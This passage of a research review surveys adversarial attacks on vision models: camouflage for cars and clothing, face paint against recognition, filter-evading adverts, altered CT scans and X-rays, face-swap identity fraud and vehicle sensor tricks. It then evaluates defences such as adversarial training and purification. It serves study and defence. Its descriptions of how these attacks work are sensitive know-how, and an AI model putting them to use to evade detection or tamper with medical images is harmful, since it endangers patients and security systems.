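The increase on the real car was 43 per cent of the simulated increase for YOLOv5, 17 per cent for YOLOv8 and 5 per cent for RT-DETR. Two older detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the camouflaged car slightly less often than the bare one. Differences of a few points may reflect changes in weather or viewpoint over the week.

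The team had designed the pattern for YOLOv3 and a different car. It lost some precision when they stretched it to fit the Peugeot and enlarged it from the scale of a model car. The uncovered windows, wheels and headlights also helped detectors recognise the vehicle.

The simulation may also exaggerate the threat. YOLOv5 missed the bare simulated car 29 per cent of the time but the bare real car only 4 per cent. The detectors were apparently already less reliable on rendered images, which made it easier for the pattern to cause a miss.

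From above, the camouflage seemed more effective. In drone photographs, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. The roof was fully covered, and the wheels were mostly out of sight. These examples come from a set of 26 pictures, without miss rates or a comparison with the bare car, so they do not show how much of the mislabelling the pattern caused.

### Painted faces and heated shirts

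Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for face-paint patterns that anyone could apply to avoid recognition. They used ChatGPT's image generator to simulate the paint on photographs, then painted the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 pictures of them in five poses at two distances. The table shows how often ten recognition models, on average, correctly matched pictures of the same person. Without paint, the figure was above 99 per cent in both settings.

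| Correct matches (%), from Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Simulated paint | Real paint |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 88.0 | 94.9 |
| Optimised pattern, restricted colours | 69.3 | 82.8 |
| Optimised pattern, any colours | 26.2 | 80.2 |

The simulation ranked the three patterns correctly but greatly overstated the difference between the two optimised ones. Making the simulation look more realistic did not help. A simple flat overlay had predicted an average accuracy of 29.2 per cent for the strongest pattern, close to the generator's prediction of 26.2 per cent and about as far from the real result.

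The effect also depended on the model. With the strongest pattern, one version of FaceNet made 48.7 per cent of the matches on real faces, while IResNet100 made 95.0 per cent. The simulation had predicted 11.7 per cent for IResNet100. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which made recognition easier than it would be on many street cameras. Several participants reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore an optimised pattern, but this was not a controlled test. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones require a closer match.

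Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report much better results for clothing in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*. They made a black T-shirt that reveals a pattern when heated and also changes how the wearer looks to an infrared camera. They report a success rate above 80 per cent in real surveillance scenes, but the visible pattern succeeded only 38 to 54 per cent of the time in their digital tests on one set of pedestrian photographs. This would be the reverse of the usual result, in which patterns work better in digital tests than in physical ones. The evidence for the physical result is a set of example frames and videos, with no breakdown by scene or detector. In those examples, the effect on ordinary cameras weakened beyond 30 metres.

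### The noRecognition project

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that sells clothing with generated patterns and aims to let people "opt out of being tracked". TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, draws a pattern and tests it against detection software. If the software still recognises the object, the model changes the pattern and tries again. Swearingen told reporters he had run about 31 million tests in a year and defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

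A single pattern does not necessarily defeat all 11 detectors. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others, and that he was still looking for one that works across many. The 31 million tests were also digital. A pattern chosen from so many attempts may exploit quirks of those detectors and fail on another one.

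For the physical test, Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris and drove it past a Flock number-plate camera during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards.

Outsiders can check Donut Media's film, which shows a weaker result. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. This fits the Peugeot test, where uncovered parts helped detectors find the car.

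Even the successful run doesn't show that the pattern caused the result. Covering the windows may itself make a car harder to recognise, so a fair test would compare the patterned car with another covered in plain vinyl, windows included, over many passes in different light. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) also reports promising results but "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

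The show notes for Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with Swearingen, distinguish person detection from facial recognition. A patterned shirt might stop a detector from finding a body, but a system that has already cropped the image to the face no longer processes the shirt. People watching the recording can still see the wearer, and a loud pattern makes that person easier to pick out.

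The day before the Def Con unveiling, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worried in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that such clothing was "mostly security theater". He did not name noRecognition, but he argued that nobody should trust such clothing without serious testing, and that even a well-tested design might fail when the recognition software changes. Swearingen's digital tests only partly meet the demand for testing, since one wrapped car is weak evidence of how a printed sweatshirt would perform.

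The Peugeot results give some support to the second point. The camouflage raised the miss rate by 13.1 percentage points for YOLOv5, 5.8 for YOLOv8 and 3.0 for the newer YOLO11. The pattern was designed for YOLOv3, so the later versions may resist it because they differ more from YOLOv3, because they are better detectors, or both. Either way, a detector update could weaken a pattern that someone had already bought.

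Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it also prevents independent researchers from testing them. Each garment in the first collection has its own pattern, so a test of one would not show whether another works. The project had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August. Its customers have no easy way to find out whether a camera has recognised them.

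## What hostile uses have been shown, and which have happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals have used adversarial images to get illicit advertisements past content filters, and researchers documented thousands of examples in 2019. The published evidence for most other hostile uses comes mainly from experiments.

A digital experiment shows whether an altered image can fool a model, usually when researchers have full access to the model and give it the file directly. A test on a deployed product also shows whether the attack survives the rest of the system, such as cropping, compression or a second check. Only confirmed misuse shows that someone will make the effort to attack a system for gain and against its owner's wishes.

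### Getting pictures past a content filter

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese platforms and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements (about one image in a thousand) that automatic filters had missed. These advertisements promote sites and apps that the platforms prohibit, so their makers profit from each one that stays online.

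The advertisers had distorted the pictures in obvious ways, for instance with noise or blur. This did not matter, because the pictures only had to remain explicit enough to attract customers. Gilmer and colleagues had imagined the same situation a year earlier in their example of the boxing pirate. Yuan and colleagues do not report any use of generative models.

Of the images the researchers found, 35.6 per cent passed all four filters they tried. The researchers counted only images that had fooled at least one filter, and the platforms had presumably already removed others, so this figure is not the attack's success rate. It does show that the same crude distortion often works on several filters at once.

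The advertising was organised. One campaign used 1,325 images to promote at least seven apps. More than 3,500 accounts distributed the images, including 1,676 hijacked from ordinary users. Some advertisers erased a competitor's contact details from an image and reused it.

A generator could keep supplying such advertisers with new pictures. Content filters also tend to do worse on generated images, which differ from photographs in style and layout, so some of these pictures might pass without deliberate distortion.

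### Passing off a generated picture as a photograph

Someone who spreads fabricated news pictures or sells fake photographs would gain from fooling detectors of AI-generated images. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) credits Carlini and Farid with the first demonstration. Using only a substitute model, without access to the detector itself, they made a detector that had separated real from generated pictures well do worse than guessing, usually rating generated pictures as more genuine than real ones. Later studies found the same weakness in newer detectors. The 2026 paper extends the finding to detectors that need no training and measure how accurately a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture.

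*RAID* (2025) reports that, in a test, a generated picture with added adversarial noise got past a deployed commercial detector. The paper also provides a set of adversarial images that transfer between detectors, so developers can test a new detector without attacking it themselves. A detector that fails on these images is not robust, but passing is weaker evidence of robustness because nobody designed the images to fool that detector.

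### Changing a medical image

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists several motives for altering a medical scan. A patient might do it to claim insurance money, and an outsider might do it to extort a hospital, sabotage a rival's research or frighten a politician into resigning. The paper's experiment and a newer one on chest X-rays test quite different attacks.

The newer attack leaves the diagnosis visible to a doctor and is meant to change only the software's answer. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) describes the method. A program compresses a radiograph to a latent, adds noise, and has Stable Diffusion reconstruct the picture, guided by a text prompt that contains an invented word. The gradient of the classifier's loss passes back through the generator to the text encoder, the network that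 converts the prompt to numbers. The program adjusts only that network, searching for an encoding of the prompt that makes the classifier fail.

The team attacked classifiers built on three architectures. One test covered a single condition, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the other covered 15 disease labels. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with a disease above a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

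| AUROC, from Pal and colleagues | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, no attack | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
| Atelectasis, PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| Atelectasis, text-guided | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 |
| 15 labels, no attack | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| 15 labels, PGD | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| 15 labels, text-guided | 0.488 | 0.453 | 0.444 |

The text-guided attack reduced most of the classifiers to roughly guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, whereas an attack that reversed every answer would have pushed it towards 0. The comparison with PGD is less convincing. With full access to a classifier, PGD usually fools it almost every time, but here it hardly affected two of the three classifiers in the atelectasis test, so its settings were probably weak. The table also omits radiographs that Stable Diffusion reconstructed with an ordinary prompt, so it doesn't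 show how much damage the reconstruction does by itself.

In the atelectasis test, a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9 per cent of the altered images. In the test with 15 labels, it stayed the same for 73.8 per cent. The attack may have changed what the other images in that test showed, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Pal and colleagues say that several radiologists should repeat the assessment.

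The attack requires access to the classifier's internals, and the team did not test whether the images also fool other classifiers. An attacker would also have to replace the file before the software processed it.

Mirsky and colleagues showed in 2019 that this last step was possible. In a penetration test at a working hospital, they secretly connected a device to the network beside a CT scanner, then intercepted and altered scans on their way to storage. Hospitals often did not encrypt this internal traffic.

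CT-GAN alters three-dimensional lung scans to change the apparent diagnosis. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the cube's centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap. One GAN, trained on large nodules, adds signs of cancer, and another, trained on tiny harmless nodules, removes them. Three radiologists and a prize-winning screening model read 80 scans without knowing that 60 had been altered.

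| Scans read as the attacker intended, out of 30, from Mirsky and colleagues | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 2 years' experience | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist with 5 years' experience | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist with 7 years' experience | 30 | 26 |
| Screening model | 30 | 26 |

On the 20 unaltered scans, the four readers made only one mistake in total. According to the paper's summary, the screening model misdiagnosed every altered scan, but the paper's detailed counts show four exceptions. After being warned about the attack, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of scans with added cancer and 87 per cent of those with cancer removed. Both figures are rough because each comes from only 15 readings.

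### Passing as someone else

Dishonest people can also use the diffusion edits that protect people's photographs. An impostor could use one to be matched to another person, and someone on a watch list could use one to avoid a match.

The success rates in the privacy studies don't apply directly to security systems, because those systems can use a different threshold. An edited portrait with a similarity of 0.30 to the victim would pass at a threshold of 0.24 but not at 0.40. A stricter threshold helps the person on the watch list, however. If their edited portrait has a similarity of 0.35 to their old photographs, the system recognises them at 0.24 but misses them at 0.40.

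An impostor, like a program facing a CAPTCHA, needs to succeed only once. But repeated attempts with the same two faces are probably not independent, and a system can lock an account after a few failures.

SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes how testers at the biometrics company iProov, working in a test environment, fed face-swapped video into a mobile identity check in place of live camera footage. They passed its test for a live person and completed verification under a false name. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which a team from MITRE, a US research organisation, used a physical attack to make a commercial service identify the wrong person. The team also relied on ordinary intrusion methods, such as finding a valid account.

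The best-known crime in this area is a tax fraud in China. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on the black market and manipulated them to get past a government identity check. The group then issued fake tax invoices worth US$76.2 million.

Later accounts describe the case differently. MITRE (2023) calls it an "adversarial attack" with losses of more than $77 million, and the vulnerability database AVID (2023) files it under "Adversarial Example" and reports that the criminals collected that sum. Both seem to have treated the face value of the invoices as money lost or gained. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which examines supposedly real attacks, attributes the fraud to deepfakes.

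### When is a fake also an adversarial image?

A deepfake or forged document shows something false, but a classifier that labels it by what it appears to show may be working perfectly. If a video convincingly shows the victim's face, both a person and the software would name the victim. They would disagree about an adversarial image. Bauer and Bindschaedler likewise treat adversarial attacks and deepfakes as separate threats posed by generative models.

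By this test, the Chinese tax fraud was probably a forgery, since nothing in the press report suggests that the criminals exploited a peculiarity of the recognition model. CT-GAN is a forgery too, because three radiologists also saw cancer in the scans that the screening model classified as cancerous. Mirsky and colleagues nevertheless describe CT-GAN as an effective adversarial attack on machine learning. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) treats its output as deepfakes.

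The test doesn't work when people cannot see the right answer. The correct label for a portrait depends on where the file came from, and nobody can reliably tell by looking whether a good generated one is a photograph. Human judgement therefore can't show whether an AI-image detector is wrong. But if the detector flags the original file and passes an altered copy that looks the same, the alteration is adversarial.

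Tests that check for a live person raise the same difficulty. A face-swapped video may pass because it is realistic, because the software responds to some irrelevant detail, or both, and the attacker may not know which. Someone who tries 50 face swaps and keeps the one the system accepts has searched for the system's weak points, as a black-box attack does, but without calculating anything. An investigator who recovers only the successful video would struggle to tell whether it came from a search like this or from luck.

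A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal any later change to the file, adversarial or not, whereas making the classifier more robust would not have stopped CT-GAN.

### Misleading a vehicle

An attacker who wants to injure someone or disrupt traffic can put a misleading object where a vehicle's cameras will see it. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists stickers, printed clothing, projected textures and patches that resemble stains on the road. Gupta and Passerone (2026) conclude in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that sensor input is the most exposed part of a vehicle's vision system, because patches, printed signs and lights are cheap and require no access to the software.

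There is less evidence about whether these attacks succeed on the road than about how easy they are to attempt. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that only 15 included real-world tests, and fewer still covered varied weather and light. Printed patterns usually lose much of their effect outside simulation, so attacks without real-world tests are probably weaker than their published results suggest. Gupta and Passerone add that results are hard to compare because studies use different datasets, models and measures.

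Many vehicles combine cameras with radar or laser sensors, and a pattern that fools the camera may not affect the others. Only seven of the 48 studies attacked such combined systems, and some of those seven interfered with just one sensor. Khan and colleagues also criticise researchers who recommend combining sensors as a defence without testing it.

Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on two sensors at once by pasting a pedestrian from a real photograph into the camera image and adding matching points to the laser scan. A person looking at that camera image would also see a pedestrian, so the simulation tests the effect of forged data more than a model's tendency to misread images. It shows what could happen if an attacker could produce such signals, but they acknowledge that distance, the infrared filters in car cameras and the precise timing required could each prevent an attacker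 from doing so.

In a test on real equipment reported in September 2026, Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). The following vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the vehicle ahead was closer than it was, and close enough to trigger automatic braking.

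The weakness lies in how a pair of cameras measures distance. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the distance follows from the size of the shift:

distance = f · B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. If f is 1,000 and B is 0.3 metres, a car 15 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one camera's image with the neighbouring stripe in the other's, measure a shift of 30 pixels and place the car at 10 metres.

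The Florida team found this error in both AI models and conventional algorithms. Fences and other regular structures can cause it too. "These things can also happen naturally," Rampazzi said, so the finding matters for safety even if no attacker ever uses it. A striped object at a crash scene would therefore not be enough to infer an attack.

### Why is the public record so thin?

One explanation is that attackers have easier methods. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*). They did collect 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. Such evasion can be as simple as leaving the logo off a page when the detector identifies brands by their logos.

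*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that monitors networks for intruders. Outsiders can seldom query such systems, so simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found, from evaluations of complete deployed systems, that attackers had options besides adversarial examples.

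The 2023 analysis that attributed the tax fraud to deepfakes examined eight supposedly real attacks, and the tax fraud was the only one in which criminals defeated a vision system. Most of the others were academic experiments or flaws that outsiders had reported to the company. It argues that an attacker with enough access for a white-box attack can usually do something simpler. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan, for example, could change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. The analysis cites success rates of 33 per cent or less for attackers with only partial knowledge of the model, compared with 100 per cent for those with full access. It also rates poisoning as unrealistic, but it predates most of the experiments on poisoned image generators.

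The other explanation is that attacks happen unnoticed. A content filter has no record of which pictures it wrongly allowed, and a single misread picture looks like an ordinary error. Companies also have little reason to publicise their failures. In the CT-GAN experiment, only one radiologist noticed anything odd before being warned, and that was some noise in a single scan. Yuan and colleagues had to build a special program to find the 4,000 advertisements in their study.

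Their study fits both explanations, since the advertisers used crude distortions and still escaped attention on a large scale. Simple, visible alterations are probably more common than the record suggests wherever each successful picture earns money and the audience doesn't mind the distortion. Attacks that need access to a model's internals are probably rare, for the reasons given in the 2023 analysis. That may change, since according to the same analysis, adversarial attacks will probably become the easiest route eventually, as companies close off the others. AI systems that can write the attack code reduce the effort further.

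Random audits would provide better evidence. The 2023 analysis recommends having people carefully relabel a random sample of a model's decisions. If one picture in 1,000 were adversarial, as in Yuan and colleagues' search, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. The auditors would still have to recognise that it was deliberate, which is obvious when hundreds of distorted pictures advertise the same apps but not when a single X-ray is misread.

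## Which defences make a vision model more resilient?

Adversarial training has the strongest record against small pixel changes. It trains a model on adversarial images with their correct labels, and the best models trained this way correctly classify about three quarters of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 62 per cent of attacked ImageNet photographs. Purification, which cleans each image with a generative model first, looks about as good on CIFAR-10 but does worse when the attacker takes the cleaning into account. Certified smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, but only for very small changes. Generative classifiers are promising but slow. There is little evidence that any of these four defences resists unrestricted adversarial images.

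Studies usually measure resilience by robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that a model still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some errors, so if two attacks give different figures for the same model, the lower one is the better estimate. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Many studies use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD.

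### Training on attacked images

In the form that Mądry and colleagues studied, adversarial training solves:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε

E is the average over the training images. The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. PGD finds an approximate answer. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. The two parts alternate, so each new batch of attacks targets the current model. Retraining on failures that developers have already found does not do this.

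*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training against a ten-step PGD attack takes nine times as much compute per training step. The finished classifier runs as fast as any other with the same architecture.

Many recent models use a variant called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty:

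L = L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the penalty is zero if the attack leaves the classifier's output unchanged. The weight β sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested different values of β on CIFAR-10 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.5 to 91.1 per cent and raised robust accuracy from 62.3 to 63.4 per cent. Raising it to 8 lowered ordinary accuracy by almost another point without improving robustness.

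### Why generated images help

Adversarial training tends to overfit. After a while the model gets better at resisting attacks on its training images and worse at resisting attacks on new ones. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs alone, the gap between its robust accuracy on training images and on new ones reached nearly 60 percentage points. The cause is still in dispute, but many researchers think 50,000 photographs are too few, since the model has to classify correctly every image within the budget around each photograph as well as the photograph itself.

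A diffusion model can supply more training images. The table gives robust accuracy on test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, measured when the network did best on a separate validation set and again at the end of training.

| Generated images, from Wang and colleagues | Robust accuracy at the best point (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
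| 500,000 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

With half a million generated images, the overfitting disappears. Each pass through the data used 50,000 images regardless of how many had been generated, so the gain came from greater variety rather than extra training. With a million generated images available, for example, a pass used 15,000 photographs and 35,000 generated images.

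Larger training sets improve resilience only with more training or a larger network. With 20 million images and six times as many training passes, the same network correctly classified 67.3 per cent of attacked images. A larger network trained on 50 million images reached 70.7 per cent on attacked images and 93.3 per cent on unattacked ones. The previous best without outside photographs was 66.1 per cent on attacked images and 88.7 per cent on unattacked ones.

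Higher-quality generated images also made the model more robust. Images made with only five denoising steps had an FID of 35.5 (lower is better) and led to a robust accuracy of 57.8 per cent, which was still higher than with no generated images. With 20 steps, FID fell to 1.8 and robust accuracy rose to 63.4 per cent.

The reason this works is less clear, since the generator was trained on only the same 50,000 photographs. Wang and colleagues think some of the generated images are hard to classify robustly. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suspect that image quality may not be the main reason for the benefit.

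The benefit of training on generated images is well established. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on generated images alone, and it correctly classified 93.3 per cent of the real test images without an attack and 71.7 per cent under attack. The ResNet-50 trained only on Qwen's pictures did far worse on real photographs, probably because Qwen's generator was not specialised for the photographs in the test set.

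### How far more data and larger models can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For a perfect generator, one of them is:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants from the fit. This β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited.

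According to the formulas, the 2023 record-holder was too large for its training budget, and a network with less than a third of its parameters then beat it by about one percentage point. The team's largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached a robust accuracy of 73.7 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 93.7 per cent.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90 per cent. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with the more than 10²¹ used to train the team's best model. Running 10³⁰ operations would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Near-human robustness on these small pictures will therefore require better methods, not just more computing power.

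To find out why there might be a ceiling, the team looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each one. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. The attack had changed 39 per cent of these so that most of the people gave them the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

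This is an exception to the rule that a pixel budget preserves the label. A change of 8/255 is small, but a CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide and may be hard to recognise to begin with. The network being attacked may matter too, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial images fooled people more often if the attack had targeted a hardened network. When the invalid images are excluded, the robust accuracy of their own network rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent, so most of its errors are on valid images.

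People also scored about 90 per cent, assuming they would have recognised every image that the network got right. This matches the predicted ceiling but is weak confirmation of it, because the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any existing model, and the human score rests on three raters from the research team and on attacks against a single network. The study does establish that some attacked images fit their new label, so 100 per cent on this test would not be a sensible goal.

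### Current records and their cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models listed there in July 2026 with undefended models on their accuracy on unaltered images. The table shows the most robust model for each test and how much of this accuracy all the listed models lost, on average, compared with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design.

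| Test and budget, from Bunzel | Leader's ordinary accuracy (%) | Leader's robust accuracy (%) | Average loss, all models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

The ImageNet loss is the most reliable of the four, because Bunzel found an undefended model of exactly the same design for every entry. For about 60 per cent of the CIFAR models, the comparison uses a related design. The CIFAR-100 loss is smaller, at 14.0 points, when only exact matches are counted. The ImageNet leader scores 12.2 points below the best undefended model, which scores 91.0 per cent, but part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data.

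Whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. On ImageNet, the listed hardened models average 73.1 per cent on ordinary images, compared with about 81.6 per cent for undefended models of the same designs, and 46.7 per cent under attack. If the undefended models got every attacked image wrong, the hardened models would give more right answers overall only when more than 15 per cent of images were adversarial. If an error on an attacked image did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even point would fall to 1.8 per cent. If only one image in 1,000 were adversarial, as in Yuan and colleagues' search for advertisements, an error on an attacked image would have to be about 180 times as harmful as an ordinary error for the hardened models to break even.

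Adversarial training also protects against random perturbations, which this calculation leaves out. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training made models more reliable under random perturbations than methods designed for that purpose did, though those methods kept more accuracy on unperturbed images.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but research has continued. Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of pictures. While a diffusion model removes noise, its inner layers compute features that describe the image. The team adds a term to adversarial training that rewards the classifier for computing similar features from the attacked image:

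L = L_AT − λ · sim( g(h_classifier), h_diffusion )

L_AT is the adversarial training loss, h stands for each model's features, g is a small network that converts one kind of feature to the other, and sim is their cosine similarity. Only training uses the diffusion model, so the finished classifier is no slower.

On CIFAR-10, the term raised a vision transformer's accuracy under attack from 71.3 to 72.0 per cent and its accuracy on ordinary images from 94.4 to 95.1 per cent. The transformer was less robust than the leader but more accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a convolutional network's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 56.4 per cent under attack and from 74.4 to 76.3 per cent on ordinary images. Its accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations, which it had not trained on, rose by 4.1 points.

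The teacher's generative training seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion features with those of a similar network trained to classify noisy images, a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 64.1 to 62.6 per cent, below the 63.4 per cent it reached without a teacher.

### Changes larger than a pixel budget

All these robust accuracies are for small perturbations, and adversarially trained models do much worse outside that setting. Song and colleagues' GAN attack fooled three of them at least 84 per cent of the time, and Chen, Cheng and colleagues' query attack reduced the average accuracy of four others to 9.6 per cent.

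Ordinary training at a larger scale may help more with visible changes. In tests of visible edits by Zimmerli and colleagues, models with ten times as much training data had attack success rates 3.2 points lower on average, but models with more data also tend to be larger. When the researchers separated the two factors, ten times the data accounted for a drop of only 0.5 points, and ten times the parameters for a drop of 12.5. Careful selection of the data may matter more than its amount, since DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, did best, slightly ahead of SigLIP, which was trained on 22 billion. These attacks did not use any model's gradients or outputs, so success rates could be much higher if an attacker adapts the attack to the model.

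The same study trained ResNet-50 networks on images covered with geometric masks. One network came close to human accuracy on a mask with a different shape but the same colours, though the protection did not carry over to masks in new colours. Training on visible changes thus seems to work for the kinds of change the developer thought to include.

### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a diffusion model to clean each image before the classifier receives it. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then runs the usual denoising steps from that noise level to produce a clean image.

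Suppose the attacker has changed each colour value by 8/255, or 0.031, and the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise at each value is typically eight times as large as the attacker's change. The denoiser has learned what natural images look like, so it restores the outline of a dog but is unlikely to restore a faint pattern that natural images lack. More noise hides the attack better but also hides more of the dog, and the denoiser may produce a different animal. DiffPure's designers had to balance these two risks when choosing the noise level.

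Attackers respond by treating the denoiser and the classifier as one large model and running PGD through both. This takes a lot of memory, and because the noise is different each time, they average the gradient over many runs, as in EOT. Kang and colleagues built their version of DiffAttack to attack defences of this kind.

Early tests skipped some of this work and made the defence look better than it was. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists three results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the same classifier and a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 81.5 per cent against an attack that only approximates the denoiser's gradient, 63.1 per cent against AutoAttack, and 46.8 per cent against PGD with averaging and a more precise gradient. DiffPure's designers calculated the gradient with a method that saved memory but was inexact, and Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that this could overstate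 robust accuracy. Their attack instead uses a denoiser that takes fewer, longer steps, so that it can calculate the gradient through all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues designed NADD to withstand such attacks by using far more noise, with a standard deviation of 16 in the main CIFAR-10 setting. That is many times the range of the picture's own values. To recover the content, each denoising step mixes the denoiser's suggestion with a pull back towards the original image:

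step = (1 − w) · (denoising direction) + w · (direction towards x + u)

Here x is the incoming image, which may be adversarial, and u is a random shift with a minimum and maximum length. The shift is meant to keep the result close enough to x to preserve its content, but too far away to restore the attack. The weight w shrinks during denoising and reaches zero before the end. When the team kept the pull on until the last step, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero because the program rebuilt the attacker's perturbation.

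The next table compares purification with an adversarially trained network from 2021 that also used generated images. The classifier design is the same in all four rows. The 2023 method is Lee and Kim's own defence, which purifies each image eight times.

| CIFAR-10 (%), from Nguyen and colleagues | Ordinary accuracy | Robust, PGD with averaging | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2021) | 87.5 | 66.0 | 63.4 |
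| DiffPure (2022) | 90.1 | 46.8 | 63.1 |
| Repeated purification (2023) | 90.2 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| NADD (2026) | 90.2 | 59.5 | 71.1 |

NADD beats adversarial training when measured by AutoAttack, but loses by 59.5 per cent to 63.4 on the lower figure in each row. Wang and colleagues describe AutoAttack as reliable for defences without randomness, but purifiers use randomness. RobustBench leaves out such defences because, as Huang and colleagues explain, adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes more resources. Newer adversarial training has widened the gap, reaching 67.3 per cent with the same classifier design in 2023.

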